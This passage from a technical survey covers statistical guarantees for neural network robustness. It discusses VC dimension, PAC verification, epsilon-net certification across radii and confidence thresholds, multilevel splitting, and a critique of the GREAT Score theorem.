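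By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,665 images are enough to limit to 5% the probability that the score of one entry, chosen in advance, is at least 3 points too high. Covering all 20,000 entries multiplies the bound on that probability by 20,000, so keeping it at 5% requires 7,167 images. It takes fewer images to find a promising entry with a few hundred and then test only that entry on 1,665 new ones.

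### VC dimension

The finite-class bound is useless when H is infinite, and it can be far too high when H is finite. A better bound uses the number of ways the class can split a set of points. A class shatters a set if its rules can produce every combination of yes and no on those points. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced the idea around 1970.

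An interval classifier labels points on a line positive if they fall inside a given interval and negative otherwise. The class of interval classifiers shatters the points 1 and 2, because there are intervals that contain neither, only the first, only the second, or both. No interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2, even though there are infinitely many intervals. The VC dimension is 4 for rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides. It is no higher because any such rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of five points also contains the rest.

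Rules of the form "yes if x is below t" have VC dimension 1, because they can't answer yes on the larger of two points and no on the smaller. They also show why the size of a class can be a poor guide to how many examples a learner needs. A learner that picks any threshold consistent with the sample makes errors only between its own threshold and the true one. Its error is below α if the sample has a point in each of the two strips of probability α on either side of the true threshold. A sample of n examples misses a given strip with probability at most exp(−αn), so ln(2/β)/α examples are enough. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, that is 369, however many thresholds the class contains. For a class of 2²⁰ thresholds, the finite-class bound gives 1,686.

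In general, a class with VC dimension d needs a number of examples between

C₁·(d + ln(1/β))/α and C₂·(d·ln(1/α) + ln(1/β))/α,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that don't depend on the class. If the VC dimension is infinite, no algorithm can learn the class. For any n, the class then shatters some set of 2n points, and n examples say nothing about the labels of the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that every learner then faces some distribution and target for which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

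The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, as it does for thresholds, intervals and rectangles, but not always. The rules that classify x as positive when sin(θx) > 0 have a single parameter, θ, but infinite VC dimension, because choosing a large enough θ can give sin(θx) any desired pattern of signs on suitable points.

A class that contains one fixed classifier has VC dimension 0, because that classifier assigns only one label to each point. This is true even of a network with a billion parameters, which is another way to see why the size of the network doesn't affect the number of samples in the test. The VC dimension matters for certification when a claim has to cover a family of failure sets at once, such as one for every radius. Epsilon-nets are used in that case.

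### PAC verification

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) presents PAC verification, a framework that combines learning and testing. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, describes the situation it addresses as a sale. A seller offers a buyer a model with 80% accuracy, claiming to have collected plenty of good data and trained the model well. The buyer can check the 80% with a modest sample, but can't easily find out whether 80% is good for this task or whether a competent seller would have reached 95%.

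The framework builds on the agnostic version of PAC learning, which doesn't assume that any rule in H is perfect. Let L(h) be the error of h, and L(H) the lowest error that any rule in H can reach. An agnostic learner has to find an h with L(h) ≤ L(H) + α. In PAC verification, a prover (the seller) proposes such an h and exchanges messages with a verifier (the buyer), who has access to samples of its own. The verifier ends by accepting a hypothesis or rejecting. Two conditions have to hold for every distribution:

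- Completeness: with an honest prover, the verifier accepts a hypothesis with error at most L(H) + α, with probability at least 1 − β.
- Soundness: with any prover, including a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, the verifier accepts a hypothesis with error above L(H) + α with probability at most β.

The verifier and the honest prover must also run in polynomial time. Some results use a weaker target, c·L(H) + α, for a constant c such as 2.

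If H contains a perfect rule, then L(H) = 0, and the verifier only has to estimate the error of the proposed hypothesis and accept if the estimate is comfortably below α. This takes on the order of 1/α² samples for any class, while learning takes at least on the order of d/α. The difference can be arbitrarily large because d can be. The sampling test for robustness is an instance of this case, with the failure rate in place of the error. With 299 samples it is sound, but it isn't complete because it rejects so many good classifiers.

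Without a perfect rule, the verifier also needs a lower bound on L(H), and sampling the proposed hypothesis gives no information about that. An error of 15% might be remarkably good for the class or very poor. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this for some classes with what they call a certificate of loss. Consider rules that answer yes at or above a threshold, and suppose the prover points to two groups of examples:

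- 15% of all examples lie below a and have the label yes.
- Another 15% lie at b or higher, where b ≥ a, and have the label no.

If a threshold gets any example in the first group right, it must lie below a, so it answers yes on the whole second group and gets all of it wrong. Otherwise, it gets the whole first group wrong. Either way, the error is at least 15%. The verifier only has to check the two percentages, which takes a fixed number of samples for a given precision.

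They extended this to rules made of d thresholds side by side. There the verifier needs roughly √d samples with c = 2, while learning needs on the order of d, even if the learner gets the same factor of 2. The verifier needs the prover's help to do this, because estimating L(H) without it takes nearly d samples. But for another sequence of classes, they proved that verifying takes as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. Mutreja and Shafer (2022) later showed in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that verification needs at least on the order of √d/α² samples. Agnostic learning needs on the order of d/α², so for d = 10,000 a prover can reduce the number of samples the verifier needs by a factor of at most about 100, ignoring constants.

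A prover can also help by having better access to data. Some classes seem to require queries, in which the learner picks an input and asks for its label. In one of Goldwasser and colleagues' protocols, the verifier has only random examples and gets the prover to make the queries. The verifier mixes in inputs whose labels it already knows, so a prover who lies often is likely to get caught.

Li and colleagues' guarantee is Hoeffding's bound on the error in one fixed network's estimated failure rate. They say that they apply PAC verification to global robustness, but their method shares little with PAC verification beyond the name, because it has no prover whose claims need checking and no class of networks to compare with.

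The guarantee compares a network's failure rate with an "optimal" value and certifies the network if the two are close. Under the true-label condition, that value is the network's own error rate. Suppose a network misclassifies 30% of images and fails the true-label condition on 31%, while another network of the same design fails it on only 3%. With an allowance of 2 percentage points, the first network is still certified. Under PAC verification, with networks of that design as the class and α = 0.02, the verifier would accept the first network with probability at most β.

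For robustness, a real lower bound on L(H) would need something like the two groups of examples above. For example, each image in a set of 3s could be paired with an image at most 2r away in an equally likely set of 8s. The midpoint of each pair would then lie within r of both images, and no classifier can label it both 3 and 8. Every classifier would therefore fail on at least one image in each pair, so its failure rate would be at least the probability of one of the two sets.

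## One sample for every radius and confidence score

The sampling test bounds the failure rate at a single radius, which the designer has to fix before seeing the results. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. Its method uses one sample to bound the failure rate for every radius and nearly every threshold on the classifier's prediction confidence.

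The claim they certify is a relaxed version of the asymmetric confidence-threshold definition, which requires every input with confidence above τ to be locally robust at radius r. Blohm and colleagues let a small share of the confident inputs fail:

P[rob(X) < r | conf(X) ≥ τ] < tolerance.

Here X is a random input, conf(X) is its softmax confidence, and rob(X) is the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, as reported by a local robustness oracle. The vertical bar restricts the probability to inputs with confidence of at least τ. Because rob(X) uses the same-prediction condition, a misclassified input can still count as robust.

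The paper uses ε for the tolerance α and δ for the error probability β, as in PAC learning. It uses ρ for r and κ for τ.

### Two numbers per input

Whether an input is a counterexample depends only on its robustness and the classifier's confidence on it, so we can treat each input as a point in a plane with these two coordinates. For each pair (r, τ), the counterexamples are the points with robustness below r and confidence of at least τ, which form a corner region bounded by those two thresholds.

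This family of corners has VC dimension 2. Suppose input A has robustness 0.02 and confidence 0.6, and input B has robustness 0.08 and confidence 0.95. The corner for r = 0.05 and τ = 0.5 contains only A, and the one for r = 0.1 and τ = 0.9 contains only B. Some corners contain both points and some contain neither, so the family shatters the two points.

It can't shatter three. Take the most robust of the three inputs and the least confident. Any corner that contains both also contains the remaining input, which is no more robust than the first and no less confident than the second. (If one input is both the most robust and the least confident, any corner that contains it contains all three.)

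As in the basic sampling test, this argument does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network. It also does not depend on the number of classes.

### Hitting every large corner

A set of points is an epsilon-net for a family of regions if every region with probability α or more contains at least one of the points. David Haussler and Emo Welzl introduced the idea in 1986. If a sample is an epsilon-net for the corners, any corner that contains no sampled input has probability below α. This holds for all corners at once, so the designer can look for empty ones after seeing the data.

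A random sample of sufficient size is very likely to be an epsilon-net. Blohm and colleagues adapt a textbook proof of this, keeping track of the constants:

1. Suppose a sample of s inputs misses a corner of probability at least α. Imagine a second sample of the same size. It should have about αs or more inputs in that corner, and it has at least half that many with probability at least 1 − exp(−αs/8).
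2. Pool the 2s inputs and deal them at random into two halves. If a corner contains αs/2 or more of them, the probability that they all land in the second half is at most 2 to the power −αs/2.
3. There are infinitely many corners, but because their VC dimension is 2, they can pick out at most (2s)² different subsets of the pooled inputs. Adding up the probabilities for all these subsets multiplies the bound by (2s)².

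The probability that the sample misses some large corner is therefore at most

(2s)² · 2^(−αs/2) / (1 − exp(−αs/8)).

Setting this equal to β and solving numerically for s, which appears in several places, gives the sample size. For α = 0.0001 and β = 0.005, the sample size is 989,534.

### The price of covering all thresholds

For a single pair (r, τ) fixed in advance, the zero-failure test would need about 53,000 samples at the same α and β. The table compares the two at β = 0.005. The middle column applies when a designer fixes a grid of 1,000 radii and 1,000 confidence thresholds in advance and divides β equally among the million pairs.

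| Tolerance α | One fixed pair | Grid of a million pairs | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 528 | 1,902 | about 7,000 |
| 0.25% | 2,117 | 7,636 | 31,635 |
| 0.01% | 52,981 | about 191,000 | 989,534 |

For a pair that isn't on the grid, the designer rounds the radius down and the threshold up, which loses little. The grid needs only a fifth of the samples at α = 0.01%, so most of the nineteenfold increase in samples comes from a formula that works for any family of VC dimension 2, and relatively little from the number of thresholds.

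Estimating failure rates would take far more samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating just one rate to within 0.0001 at β = 0.005 takes about 300 million. Blohm (2025) developed the method in his thesis, *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, and gives the smaller number of samples as the reason for using epsilon-nets.

The drawback is that an epsilon-net gives no information about a corner containing even one sampled input. The zero-failure test has the same weakness, but here the sample may contain a million inputs, and a single confident, fragile image among them prevents the claim for every corner that contains it.

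### An earlier attempt with balls

The corners replaced a less successful choice of regions. *Distillation Based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees* (Indri, Blohm et al., 2024) trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The training also aligns the two networks' gradients, so that they respond similarly to small changes in the input. Assuming a formal verifier can prove the student globally robust, the paper derives how many samples it takes to transfer the guarantee to the teacher with high probability.

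That assumption is demanding, since even in 2026 no image classifier had an exact guarantee covering all images. The epsilon-net was also a poor fit. According to Blohm, its regions were balls in the network's input space. An epsilon-net supports claims only about regions that contain no sampled point. We learn nothing useful about the classifier from knowing that some ball of images is improbable, but we do learn about its robustness from an empty corner.

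Balls also require many samples. In a space with 784 dimensions, such as that of MNIST images, L2 balls have VC dimension 785, so the general formula would require about 470 million samples at α = 0.0001 and β = 0.005.

### Why the theorem divides by p_min

An empty corner bounds the probability that an input is both confident and fragile. This probability can be small simply because few inputs are confident. If only one input in 20,000 reaches confidence τ, the probability is below 0.0001 even if all of those inputs are fragile.

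The designer wants to know what share of the confident inputs fail, which is

P[rob(X) < r and conf(X) ≥ τ] / P[conf(X) ≥ τ].

The epsilon-net bounds the numerator from above by α. The denominator needs a lower bound, p_min, which the same sample provides. The method sorts the sampled inputs by confidence and sets a cut-off τ_max with somewhat more than a share p_min of the sample above it. With 989,534 inputs and p_min = 1%, the paper's formula leaves about 13,100 inputs, or 1.3%, above the cut-off, and the extra 0.3 percentage points allow for sampling error.

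Each of the two bounds gets half of the error probability, which is why the sample sizes above use β = 0.005 for an overall β of 0.01. The main theorem then says that, with probability at least 1 − β over the sample, the following holds for every radius r and every threshold τ ≤ τ_max:

if no sampled input has rob < r and conf ≥ τ, then P[rob(X) < r | conf(X) ≥ τ] < α/p_min.

Blohm and colleagues call a classifier "probably approximately globally robust", or PAG robust, if it passes. Unlike Fijalkow and Gupta's definition, this guarantee has both an error probability and a tolerance. With α = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, the tolerance for confident inputs is 1%, a hundred times α.

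The bound is usually tighter than α/p_min, its worst-case value at the cut-off. The failure rate among inputs that reach confidence τ is below 0.02% if half of all inputs reach it, and below 0.01% if all of them do.

A designer interested in only one pair of radius and confidence score can run the oracle far less often. Measuring confidence takes only one run of the network, so the designer can draw inputs, discard the unconfident ones, and check the rest with the oracle. To bound the failure rate at 1% with β = 0.005, 528 checks without a failure are enough. If 1% of inputs are confident enough, finding 528 of them takes about 53,000 draws, but only those 528 need the oracle.

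The lower bound on the denominator also prevents the vacuous guarantees that Athavale and colleagues acknowledge are possible under the exact definition. The PAG theorem bounds the failure rate only for confidence thresholds up to τ_max, so each bound applies to at least a share p_min of inputs. The theorem is also less sensitive to the scale of the scores. With two classes, dividing every score by 100 lowers the confidences but keeps their order, so the same inputs lie above the cut-off and the theorem certifies the same radii. With more classes, rescaling can change the order.

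### The map from confidence to robustness

All the empty corners together form a staircase. For each confidence τ up to τ_max, let M(τ) be the lowest robustness among sampled inputs with confidence of at least τ. This is the largest radius the sample can certify at that threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the sample contained only these five inputs:

| Confidence | Robustness |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.01 |
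| 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 |

M is 0.01 for thresholds up to 0.55, 0.03 from there to 0.80, and 0.06 from there to 0.99 (ignoring the cut-off). The second and fourth inputs don't affect M, because for each of them a more confident input is less robust.

Building the map takes little more than sorting the sample. After that, a new input requires only one run of the network, to get its confidence, and no call to the oracle. If the confidence is 0.75, the map gives a robustness of 0.03.

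The theorem's probability is an average over all inputs with confidence of at least 0.75, and most of these may have confidence close to 1. The guarantee is therefore weaker for inputs with confidence near 0.75 if they are rare. At α = 0.0001, if one input in a thousand has a confidence between 0.75 and 0.76, up to 10% of those inputs could be less robust than M(0.75). If only one input in 20,000 has a confidence in that range, all such inputs could be less robust than M(0.75).

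Blohm and colleagues also bound the probability that a random input falls below the whole map. The area under the staircase is a union of corners, one for each step, and each has a probability below α. A map with |M| steps therefore satisfies

P[rob(X) < M(conf(X))] < |M| · α.

With 60 steps and α = 0.0001, the limit is 0.6%. Rounding the radii down to a few fixed values reduces the number of steps and keeps the guarantee valid, though the certified radii shrink.

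A separate test can support this overall claim with fewer images. Once the map is fixed, an input that falls below it counts as an ordinary failure, so the exact binomial bound applies to fresh inputs. In the worst run of the group that produced maps with up to 60 steps, 9 of 10,000 test images fell below the map. If the test images are independent draws, the true share is below 0.19% with 99% confidence. The test used about a hundredth as many images as the epsilon-net.

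### Experiments on 40 networks

Blohm and colleagues used four network designs, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They trained five copies of each design in the standard way and five with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The resulting 40 networks have between 39,000 and 9.5 million parameters.

They used two kinds of oracle. The first is projected gradient descent with unusually small steps, which returns the L-infinity distance to the first adversarial example it finds. On CIFAR-10, each step changes a pixel value by 0.1/256, and the attack takes up to 500 steps. The second is auto_LiRPA, an incomplete verifier, combined with a halving search for the largest radius it can prove safe. They also adapted Marabou, a slower formal verifier, but it took too much computation for the main experiments.

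The attack runs used 989,534 images each, with α = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, for a tolerance of 1% among confident inputs. The verifier runs used 31,635 images, with α = 0.0025 and p_min = 0.05, for a tolerance of 5%. Both sets of runs used β = 0.01.

The same oracle was run on the 10,000 test images to check whether the guarantees hold on new data. A run is consistent if the share of confident test images below M(τ) stays within the tolerance at every threshold and the total number of images below the map is no higher than expected.

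| Network | Parameters | Training | Oracle | Steps in map | Consistent runs | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FeedForward | 39,000 | standard | verifier | 13–15 | 25 of 25 | 8.3 |
| MNIST, FeedForward | 39,000 | TRADES | verifier | 6–9 | 25 of 25 | 8.3 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 1.7 million | standard | verifier | 5 | 15 of 15 | 245 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 1.7 million | TRADES | verifier | 3–4 | 13 of 15 | 246 |
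| MNIST, FeedForward | 39,000 | standard | attack | 38–46 | 25 of 25 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, FeedForward | 39,000 | TRADES | attack | 14–22 | 19 of 25 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 272,000 | standard | attack | 3 | 17 of 25 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 272,000 | TRADES | attack | 24–42 | 25 of 25 | 133 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 9.5 million | standard | attack | 4–5 | 25 of 25 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 9.5 million | TRADES | attack | 26–60 | 22 of 25 | 308 |

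Nearly a million attacks on the largest network took about five hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Attacking the same network after standard training took 39 minutes, probably because the attack stops at the first error, and errors are closer to the input when the network is less robust.

The maps also show differences that a single average would hide. In an earlier round of experiments, Blohm compared two MNIST networks and found that the adversarially trained one was much more robust than the other at high confidence but less robust at low confidence. In that round, 62 of 64 runs were consistent.

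### The 19 inconsistent runs

Of the 230 runs in the main experiments, 211 were consistent. With β = 0.01, one would expect at most two or three false guarantees, though many runs share a network and its data, so they aren't independent.

Blohm and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the other 19. Five of the six inconsistent FeedForward runs used the same split of the data, which may have differed from the test images by chance. They report something similar for ResNet20. Without these cases, they count 5 inconsistent runs out of 180, or 2.8%, which they consider close to β. But this calculation drops two whole rows of the table because of their results, and those rows include 36 consistent runs. Across all runs, 8.3% were inconsistent.

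Two of the 19 seem to be miscounted. In a verifier run, the number of test images below the map should average at most 10,000 × 0.0025 = 25 per step, but the paper uses a limit of 10. The ConvBig maps after TRADES training have at least three steps, so their limit is at least 75. None of their 15 runs had more than 44 such images, so all 15 are consistent under the paper's theorem.

Chance could plausibly explain the nine inconsistent FeedForward and VGG11 runs. At the highest thresholds, only about 130 of the 10,000 test images are confident enough to count, so two images below the map are enough to push the observed failure rate above 1%. Even if the true failure rate were 0.5%, this would happen about 14% of the time.

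The results of the eight ResNet20 runs are harder to attribute to chance. Their maps have three steps, so on average at most three test images should fall below them, but in the worst run eight did. If the true average were three, a count that high would have a probability of about 1%. This suggests that the sampled images were not representative of the test images.

### What the sample and the oracle can support

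The theorem requires independent draws from the data distribution, but a million such draws were not available. Blohm and colleagues instead held back a fifth of the training images (12,000 for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10), sampled from them repeatedly, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/256 to each pixel. In an attack run on CIFAR-10, each image therefore appears about 99 times on average, with different noise each time.

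Strictly, the guarantee covers only noisy copies of those particular photographs. 10,000 photographs are too few to support α = 0.0001 for the distribution they came from by this kind of argument. Even for one pair fixed in advance, 10,000 independent inputs without a failure certify only α = 0.00053 at β = 0.005. Adding noise produces more images, but they show the same objects. Blohm and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may weaken the guarantee. They also prove a version of the theorem for samples from a different distribution, but applying it requires knowing how far apart the two distributions are.

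Sampling from a generative model would avoid this problem, and the theorem would then hold exactly as stated, for the generator's images.

The choice of oracle determines what "robust" means in the result. The theorem holds for any function that assigns a number to each input, including the distance at which a given attack succeeds. A verifier such as auto_LiRPA can only underestimate the true robustness, so the map is conservative. An attack can overestimate it, so Blohm interprets the attack-based guarantees as applying only to that kind of attack.

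The test images can't reveal this gap, since their robustness was measured with the same attack. A stronger attack might find errors well below the map in all 150 attack runs, including those counted as consistent. The verifier-based results don't have this problem, but they cover only handwritten digits and stop at 1.7 million parameters and a tolerance of 5%.

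## Replacing the worst case by a rate or an average

Most of the guarantees so far allow a small share of non-robust inputs, but they count an input as non-robust if the ball around it contains a single error. Ruling out such an error requires a verifier, and verifiers can't handle the largest networks. Several authors have therefore also relaxed the condition inside the ball. One approach limits the share of the ball that fails, another averages the distance to the nearest error, and a third uses a condition on random pairs of inputs.

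### Tolerating a share of each ball

Li and colleagues count an input as robust at threshold t if at most a share t of the points in its ball violate the local condition. The cumulative robustness function gives the share of inputs that qualify:

R(t) = P[the share of the ball around X that fails is at most t],

where X is a random input. Suppose the failing shares for four equally likely images are 0, 10⁻¹², 10⁻⁷ and 0.01. Then R is 25% at t = 0, 50% at t = 10⁻¹⁰ and 75% at t = 10⁻⁵. At t = 0, R is one minus the ordinary failure rate. A plot of R against t, the cumulative robustness curve, lets a designer choose how many errors per ball to accept and read off how many inputs meet that standard.

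The random inputs come from the probabilistic program that composes handwritten characters. An expert uses prior knowledge to design the program's random choices, aiming for a distribution that concentrates on meaningful characters, stays away from the true class boundaries, and takes little compute to sample. Li and colleagues decided against sampling from the classifier's own decision regions because these may cross the true boundaries between classes.

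### Multilevel splitting

A tiny share of failing points is hard to measure by random sampling. By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95% confidence that the share is below 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 random points without a failure, and showing that it is below 10⁻¹⁵ takes about 3 × 10¹⁵. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) instead uses multilevel splitting, a technique from the 1950s that breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common ones.

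The method needs a number that shows how close each point is to failing. For a classifier, this is the margin h, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. A point fails when h reaches zero. With the settings that Li and colleagues chose, the method works like this:

1. Draw 200 random points in the ball and compute h for each.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of the points reach, and discard the rest.
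3. Copy the survivors until there are 200 points again.
4. Move each copy ten times by a small random step, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or takes h below the level. This spreads the copies over the part of the ball above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

The estimated share is the product of the fractions of points that survived each level. If nine levels each keep 10% and then 30% of the points fail, the estimate is 0.3 × 10⁻⁹, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Estimating a share of about 10⁻¹⁰ takes roughly 20,000 runs of the network, compared with tens of billions for plain sampling.

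If the ball contains no errors, the levels approach zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen value, P_min, and report an estimate of zero. They correctly note that the final estimate would have been below P_min, but the true share of errors could still be higher, because the points may all have moved towards one part of the ball while a larger region of errors lies elsewhere. Any failure the method finds proves that errors exist, but they acknowledge that a result of zero is only a statistical estimate.

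### Predicting the share from a few points

Splitting took over 100 seconds per image on a desktop computer, so Li and colleagues ran it on only some of the images and predicted the results for the others.

The prediction uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the margin h at 200 random points in the ball around an image. If h is normally distributed, the share of points that fail is Φ(μ/σ), where μ is negative for a robust image. With μ = −6 and σ = 1, this share is about 10⁻⁹. A normal distribution is plausible because a small perturbation changes h by roughly a weighted sum of many independent pixel changes. RoMA relies on a similar fit. But for shares as small as 10⁻¹⁵, even a slight departure from the normal curve can make the prediction wrong by orders of magnitude.

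To correct for this, Li and colleagues compare the two methods on the images for which they ran splitting. They fit a straight line relating the logarithms of the two estimates and use it to adjust the normal prediction for the other images. They call the combination ACE.

They tested it on a network that classifies handwritten characters from the Omniglot data set, using the same-prediction condition. The table gives the estimated share of robust images, with the standard deviation over 30 repetitions in brackets.

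| Method | Images | Images with splitting | Seconds | t = 10⁻⁵ | t = 10⁻¹⁰ | t = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 100,000 points per image | 25 | 0 | 7,357 | 96.7% (4.5) | – | – |
| Splitting only | 70 | 70 | 7,262 | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
| ACE | 100 | 20 | 2,173 | 95.2% (2.4) | 86.7% (4.4) | 74.0% (6.7) |
| ACE | 100 | 60 | 6,512 | 95.3% (2.1) | 88.7% (3.2) | 76.1% (5.0) |
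| ACE | 400 | 60 | 6,570 | 94.9% (0.9) | 85.8% (1.6) | 73.5% (2.9) |
| ACE | 800 | 60 | 6,878 | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

About 95% of images are robust at t = 10⁻⁵, 86% at 10⁻¹⁰ and 74% at 10⁻¹⁵. For roughly a fifth of the images, then, the failing share lies between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵. Drawing 100,000 random points in one of those balls would usually turn up no errors, although the ball contains some. (The description of this experiment doesn't give the radius. Other experiments in the paper use L-infinity radii of 0.05 and 0.1.)

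With the regression, going from 100 to 800 images adds six minutes to the run, whereas splitting for the extra 700 images would take about 20 hours.

### Whether Hoeffding's guarantee survives

Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to justify plain sampling but give no error bound for the regression. The inequality covers the error from choosing images at random. If the status of 800 images were known exactly, the margin would be 4.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. The inequality doesn't cover error in the fitted line, which all 740 predicted images share, so adding more of them doesn't average that error out.

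The table shows signs of this. At t = 10⁻¹⁵, the standard deviation falls from 5.0 points with 100 images to 2.9 with 400, but is still 2.8 with 800. If the choice of images were the only source of error, the standard deviation with 800 images would be about 1.6.

Repeating the experiment also can't reveal a bias that is the same in every run. Li and colleagues treat all their methods as unbiased and conclude that the one with the smallest standard deviation should be the most accurate. But at t = 10⁻¹⁵, splitting alone gives 76.4%, while ACE with 400 or 800 images gives 73.5%. Over 30 repetitions, this difference is almost three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

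ACE's figures are useful estimates, but they have no PAC guarantee. One way to get one would be to run splitting on fresh images and count how often the regression puts an image on the wrong side of t. Even if this never happened in 60 images, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 4.9%, which would have to be added to Hoeffding's margin. The guarantee would still assume that splitting itself gives the right answer.

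### Averaging a claimed radius

*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) averages a distance instead of counting failures. It defines a classifier's true global robustness as the mean of Δ over the images from a generator, where Δ is the L2 distance from an image to the nearest image with a different prediction, or zero if the original image is misclassified.

Even if we knew this mean exactly, many images could still be fragile. A mean of 0.5 could come from a classifier with Δ = 0.5 on every image, or from one with Δ = 1 on half the images and Δ = 0 on the other half.

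Computing Δ exactly is as hard as exact verification, so they replace it with a score that takes one run of the network. If the outputs f₁, f₂, … lie between 0 and 1 and the true class is c, the score of an image is

g = √(π/2) · max(f_c − highest other output, 0).

If the classifier outputs 0.7 for the true class and 0.2 for the runner-up, g is about 0.63. The GREAT Score is the mean of g over generated images. According to the paper's first theorem and the *GREAT Score* project page, the score is a certified lower bound on the mean of Δ.

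This result would be remarkable because the method needs no access to the weights and works for networks of any size. On CIFAR-10 it took at most 0.04 seconds per image, while AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, took 3.6 to 61 seconds.

The distance to the decision boundary depends on both the lead of one output over another and how quickly the outputs can change. Leino and colleagues account for the rate of change by dividing the lead by the sum of two Lipschitz constants. The GREAT Score divides it by √(2/π), or about 0.80, for every network.

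### What the proof establishes

The constant comes from a result about smoothing. Averaging any function with values between 0 and 1 over standard Gaussian noise around each point gives a function that changes by at most √(2/π) per unit of distance, however abruptly the original function changes.

Li, Chen and Ho apply this to the lead of the true class, viewed as a function of the generator's noise z. It follows that if every noise vector z moves by the same vector v, the mean lead changes by at most √(2/π)·‖v‖. The proof then goes wrong in two ways:

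- It replaces the shift in the noise, G(z + v), with a change to the image, G(z) + δ. The smoothing result doesn't cover changes to the image, because the average is over z.
- It applies the same change to every image. The mean of Δ allows a different perturbation for each image, which is much easier for an attacker.

The argument proves only that no single shift of all the noise vectors by less than the score can bring the mean lead down to zero. This is far weaker than a lower bound on the average distance to an error.

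A simple example shows that the theorem is false. Suppose each image is a single pixel with a brightness spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is "dark" below 0.5 and "light" above. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 makes no errors, and the average distance to the boundary is 0.25. If its outputs are close to 0 and 1 nearly everywhere, its GREAT Score is close to √(π/2), or about 1.25, although no two images are more than 1 apart.

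The same problem affects real networks. Multiplying all the scores by a large number before converting them to outputs changes no prediction, so Δ stays the same for every image. But it pushes the lead towards 1 on every correctly classified image, and the GREAT Score towards 1.25 times the accuracy. Rescaling can therefore make the claimed bound false, whereas under the confidence-threshold definitions it could leave a guarantee true but empty.

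Li, Chen and Ho rescale a network's outputs in a step they call calibration. For the CIFAR-10 network Rebuffi_extra, this raised the score from 0.507 to 1.216. Both numbers are supposed to be certified lower bounds for the same decisions.

They checked the bound against an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. On 20 generated images, the score was always smaller than the perturbation the attack found, and for all 17 networks the average score was below the average perturbation. This is weak evidence, because an attack gives only an upper limit on Δ. For one network, the calibrated score was 1.040 and the average perturbation was 1.097, so an attack that found perturbations 6% smaller on average would contradict the bound.

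If the radii came from a verifier and were capped at some maximum, Hoeffding's inequality would give a valid lower bound on the mean of Δ, so averaging certified radii is not a problem in itself.

### Precision and rankings

The paper's second theorem says how many images are enough to estimate the mean of g to within a margin m with error probability β:

n ≥ 32e · ln(2/β) / m².

The experiments use 500 images. At 95% confidence, the theorem gives a margin of error of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1.25. The proof omits a factor of √(π/2), and restoring it widens the margin to 1.00. Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, because every g lies between 0 and 1.25, and it gives a margin of 0.08. The estimates are precise enough to separate a network that scores 0.124 from one that scores 0.583, but they measure the average lead, not robustness.

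The score may still be useful for ranking networks. Li, Chen and Ho compared it with RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. Over the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between the GREAT Score and RobustBench was 0.66, and calibration raised it to 0.90. The GREAT Score's correlation with accuracy under AutoAttack on the same generated images was lower, at 0.37 before calibration and 0.69 after.

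The calibrated figures are probably optimistic. Calibration runs the kind of attack that the score was meant to make unnecessary. It attacks the generated images, then chooses the scaling for which the scores best match the perturbations found. The paper also uses the best of four ways of converting scores to outputs, which after calibration gave correlations with RobustBench of −0.50, −0.25, 0.71 and 0.90. Nobody knows in advance which conversion will work for a new set of networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the correlation was 0.8, but with only five networks.

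Li, Chen and Ho also scored six online services that classify faces by gender, using 500 generated faces for each of four groups. Every service scored lower on faces with glasses. BetaFace had the largest gap, scoring 0.547 with glasses and 0.973 without. Comparing groups within one service makes more sense than comparing services, because the same conversion produces both scores. They also ran an attack with 100 queries on one service, which left 65.8% of the answers correct for faces with glasses and 89.0% for faces without. But the score also falls when a service makes more mistakes or is less confident, so sensitivity to small perturbations may not be the cause of a low score.

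### Random pairs of inputs

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, drop the ball around a chosen input altogether. They draw two inputs x and y independently from the same distribution and ask whether the network treats them similarly if they happen to be close. In the notation used here, with s(x) for the list of class scores, they require

P[‖s(x) − s(y)‖ ≤ k·‖x − y‖, given that ‖x − y‖ ≤ r] ≥ 1 − α.

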